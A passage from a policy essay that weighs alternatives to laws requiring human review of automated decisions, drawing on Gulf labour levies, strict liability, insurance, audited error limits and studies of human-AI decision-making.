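A firm can fake a Saudi employee more easily than it can hide a foreign one who needs a visa. It could still employ foreigners off the books or lobby for a cut in the levy on them. The Jeddah Chamber of Commerce asked the ministry to cancel the levy for firms with equal numbers of Saudis and foreigners, and the head of one of the chamber's committees warned that 25 to 30 percent of private businesses might close, according to Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia's expat tax conundrum*.

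From the start, firms with five or fewer employees did not have to pay the 2018 levy, as PwC's *Saudi Arabia eases expat levy requirement for “smaller” entities* (2018) explains. By the IMF's figures, firms of that size employed about a quarter of foreign workers. The government exempted industrial and exporting firms in 2019, and firms with up to nine employees in 2020. In December 2025 the cabinet abolished the levy for licensed factories to make them more competitive (Saudi Gazette, *What does Saudi Arabia’s decision to scrap the expat levy mean*, 2025). Factories employ 847,000 people, about 31 percent of them Saudi, so the change covers roughly 580,000 foreigners.

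Even so, the Saudi levy has lasted longer than Bahrain's, perhaps partly because of the money it raises. Zawya's *What effect have expat fees had on the Saudi economy?* reports that the finance ministry expected SR56.4 billion from the levy in 2019, about twice as much as the year before. That revenue gives the state a reason to keep the fee, but also a reason to want plenty of foreigners to pay it.

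No Gulf state has charged a fee close to the full wage gap, so Hertog's proposal has never been properly tested. Firms have lobbied against the lower fees that states did charge and won exemptions, which weakened the fees much as nominal hiring weakened the quotas. However, everyone can see these exemptions, whereas firms can get around a quota privately.

### A charge for each unreviewed decision

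The obvious equivalent for AI would be a charge on every automated decision that nobody reviews. In the earlier example, a real review costs $10 and catches errors worth $1 to the firm, so a charge of more than $9 would make real review the cheaper choice for an honest firm. But it would also give a dishonest firm more reason to fake review, since a nominal review costing $0.17 would avoid the whole charge. To count the unreviewed decisions, a regulator would first have to find out which reviews were real, whereas a labour ministry can count foreign workers from visa records.

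A better design would charge firms for every automated decision and refund part of the charge when their reviewers prove that they catch errors. Suppose 2 percent of decisions are wrong and each error costs the person affected $2,000. The expected harm is $40 per decision, so the firm is charged $40. If its reviewers catch half of the errors that a regulator plants to test them, the firm gets back $20 per decision, which easily covers the cost of real review. If they catch 5 percent, it gets back $2.

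If the software improves until only 0.2 percent of decisions are wrong, the charge falls to $4 and the refund for catching half of the errors falls to $2. The firm would then stop reviewing and pay the charge, which would be the right choice on these numbers because each $10 review would prevent only $2 of harm. A law that requires review of every decision would still make the firm spend the $10.

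The regulator would have to know the error rate and the typical loss, and keep both up to date. It would also have to define what counts as one decision, or firms could combine a hundred into one. At $40 per decision, the firm would owe $40 million a year before refunds, four times what real review costs. Given the Gulf's experience with much smaller fees, such a charge seems unlikely to get through a legislature intact.

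### Strict liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm its decisions cause, however careful it was. A nominal reviewer's signature is therefore no defence, and a court doesn't have to decide whether her review was meaningful. The firm can use reviewers, better software or anything else that reduces errors. Strict liability also removes much of the firm's reason to keep an employee in the moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for the system's failures.

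The difficulty is that many people never claim. Let e be the software's error rate, h the share of errors that a real reviewer catches, L the loss from each error, and s the share of injured people who obtain compensation. If c is the cost of a review, liability makes review worthwhile when

e × h × s × L > c.

With the same figures, each review prevents $20 of harm, so the firm would spend $10 on a review only if at least half of the injured people obtained compensation. Cigna expected 5 percent of patients to appeal its PxDx rejections. If only 5 percent of injured people obtained compensation, each review would save the firm $1 in damages. A court could correct for the missing claims by awarding 20 times the loss, but a patient who had lost $2,000 would then receive $40,000, and awards that large would attract people with weak claims.

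Liability works much better when the harm is obvious. Uber's test car had clearly hit Elaine Herzberg, and the company settled with her family. But a woman rejected by hiring software along with 199 other applicants may never learn why, and could hardly prove that a fair process would have chosen her. A refused borrower has a similar problem. So although money is poor compensation for a death, strict liability is a more plausible substitute for a required operator than for a required reviewer.

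The European Union's new product liability rules have the same limitation. They are due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under them, software producers are liable, even if they were not at fault, when a defect injures someone, damages property or destroys personal data. A court can presume a defect if the producer withholds evidence. But the rules do not cover purely financial losses, such as a wrongly refused loan, and they apply mainly to the company that made the software, not to the bank that used it.

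The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that small firms may be unable to pay what they owe. An insurer would also have its own reason to test a client's software and reviewers before setting the premium, and could test them more often than a regulator could. But it charges only for the claims it expects to pay. A firm might make 10,000 decisions a year and get 200 wrong. If everyone affected claimed, the errors would cost $400,000, and real review that halved them would cost $100,000 and save $200,000. If only 5 percent claimed, the same review would save $10,000, and a sensible insurer would have no reason to insist on it.

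Insurers also need claims not to arrive all at once. If a thousand lenders use the same model, one bad update could make them all refuse the same kind of applicant at the same time. In late 2025, several American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies, which suggests that businesses might struggle to find such insurance if a law required it.

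### Limits on measured errors

A legislature could instead limit how many errors a firm may make and leave the staffing to the firm. An insurer could comply with excellent software and three reviewers, but employing 200 careless reviewers would not excuse it for exceeding the limit. Firms would gain nothing by hiring people who review in name only, because the regulator would count wrong decisions rather than reviewers.

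Independent auditors would have to measure the errors by rechecking a random sample of final decisions. If they find no errors among n decisions, they can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n.

| Error limit | Decisions to recheck, if none is wrong | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $300,000 |

A firm with a million decisions could afford any of these, since reviewing all its decisions would cost $10 million. But a firm with only 10,000 decisions a year could not show that it met the strictest limit even if it rechecked every decision for two years. Auditors would also usually find a few errors, and the samples would then have to be larger.

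The effect of an error limit depends heavily on which decisions the auditors count. Suppose an insurer approves 900,000 claims correctly and refuses 100,000, of which 5,000 should have been approved. Its error rate is 0.5 percent of all decisions but 5 percent of refusals. A limit on the overall rate would let the large number of correct approvals mask the wrongful refusals. Firms that start well below the limit may also let their error rates rise toward it, just as Saudi firms with many Saudi employees moved down toward the lowest Green band.

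An auditor also needs a right answer to measure errors against. Relins and Birks argue that developers of narrow AI decide what counts as correct when they define the task, so an auditor can calculate an error rate for a face-matching system. General-purpose AI produces arguments and summaries, for which there is often no agreed standard. A 2025 study that Relins and Birks cite found that even software code, which a computer can test automatically, is often unfit for use after it has passed the tests.

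Auditors could avoid some of this difficulty by judging the decision rather than the text behind it. They may agree that an insurer should have paid for a back operation even if they can't agree on how to grade the AI's two-page explanation. This would not help with police intelligence reports, where the text itself is what auditors have to judge.

### When the software is more accurate than its reviewer

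All of these alternatives let a firm do without reviewers if its software is good enough, while a law that requires a human reviewer makes the firm keep one even when the reviewer makes the decisions worse.

A reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the software to improve on it. She only has to correct more decisions than she spoils. If f is the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns, she helps when

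e × h > (1 − e) × f.

The good but fallible reviewer from the earlier comparison catches 70 percent of errors and wrongly overturns 0.3 percent of correct decisions. If the software makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, she corrects 70 and introduces about 30, leaving about 60. If it makes only ten, she corrects seven and still introduces about 30, leaving about 33. So she cuts errors by 40 percent in the first case but more than triples them in the second. She would probably also catch a smaller share of errors once they became so rare.

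The best-known evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone, particularly in making decisions. Adding the AI tended to improve results when the person was better, but adding a person tended to worsen them when the AI was better. These experiments used systems that are now very old, and AI has since become better than people at more tasks.

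Later work suggests that it helps to choose which cases people see. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky reported an online fact-checking experiment in 2025. Participants gave too little weight to the AI's predictions and put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing.

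MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, tested something similar in breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal. In the other, software marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. Radiologists in the software group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, according to 2025 results. Results from 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in that group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 under the usual method). The trial is evidence against requiring two people to read every scan, but it did not test screening without a human reader.

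Reviewers can also add very little. Anthropic found that its testers refused almost none of the dangerous commands that the automated check had missed. The Texas clinicians in the WISeR program made much more difference, but they saw only the requests that had not passed at first. Their work fits the fact-checking result better than a rule that someone must look at everything.

### The case against the mandate, and for it

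Ben Green, the University of Michigan researcher who counted the human oversight policies, argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt systems they should have rejected, by creating the expectation that someone will catch the mistakes. Green would replace them with institutional oversight. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works, and submit both to public review.

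Michigan's MIDAS system illustrates Green's point. Human review seems to have roughly halved its rate of false fraud accusations, and the agency might have presented that as successful oversight. People at a public hearing would more likely have asked why the state was using a system that, even with human review, was wrong about nearly half of the people it accused. But institutional oversight can also become a formality. An agency that wants a system can commission a favourable study, and a hearing cannot detect faults that appear months later.

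Defenders of human review reply that a person can still notice a failure nobody anticipated, hear an appeal and take responsibility. These are good reasons to involve people, but most of them do not require a person to review every case.

The argument from unusual failures is the strongest of the three. If a software update starts to mishandle 1 percent of claims, a careful check of 300 random claims has a 95 percent chance of including at least one mishandled claim, and someone with the authority can then stop the system. Reviewing all one million claims would find the fault sooner, but only if the reviewers were paying attention. A sample is not enough when mistakes are rare and irreversible. If software is about to cut off a patient's life-sustaining treatment or identify a man for arrest, someone should check that case before it acts. Such decisions are few enough that a reviewer would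 have time to examine each one properly.

Appeals cover only the cases that people contest, and many people never appeal, so an agency would also need to send some uncontested refusals to the same independent reviewers. If it refused 100,000 of a million claims, patients appealed 5 percent of those refusals, and the agency added another 5 percent at random, the reviewers would have about 10,000 cases instead of a million. They could spend an hour on each for less than a tenth of the cost of spending ten minutes on every decision.

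Whoever is held responsible for a system needs to be able to change it and pay for the damage it causes. Someone who signs 480 decisions a day can do neither. It is more honest to hold a senior manager accountable for the system's measured error rate, and strict liability would make the firm pay whether or not anyone had signed.

The remaining argument for requiring a human does not depend on accuracy. Many people believe that a person should decide whether someone goes to prison or loses custody of a child, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. This argument does require a person in every case, and that person must actually consider the case, so a nominal reviewer fails here more completely than anywhere else. Few people would extend the argument to a rejected $350 vitamin D test, where most patients would presumably prefer the more accurate decision.

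A firm that wants to save $10 million on reviewers has an incentive to conclude that its software does better without them, and its own tests will probably support that conclusion. A legislature could therefore keep the requirement as a default and exempt firms that independent auditors find make fewer errors without review than with it. American railway regulators already use a version of this approach for large railroads that want to run trains with one person. A firm could produce such evidence within a few years for software that reads mammograms, but it might not be able to for general-purpose AI that writes assessments with no agreed right answer. The requirement would then stay in place where real review costs the most.
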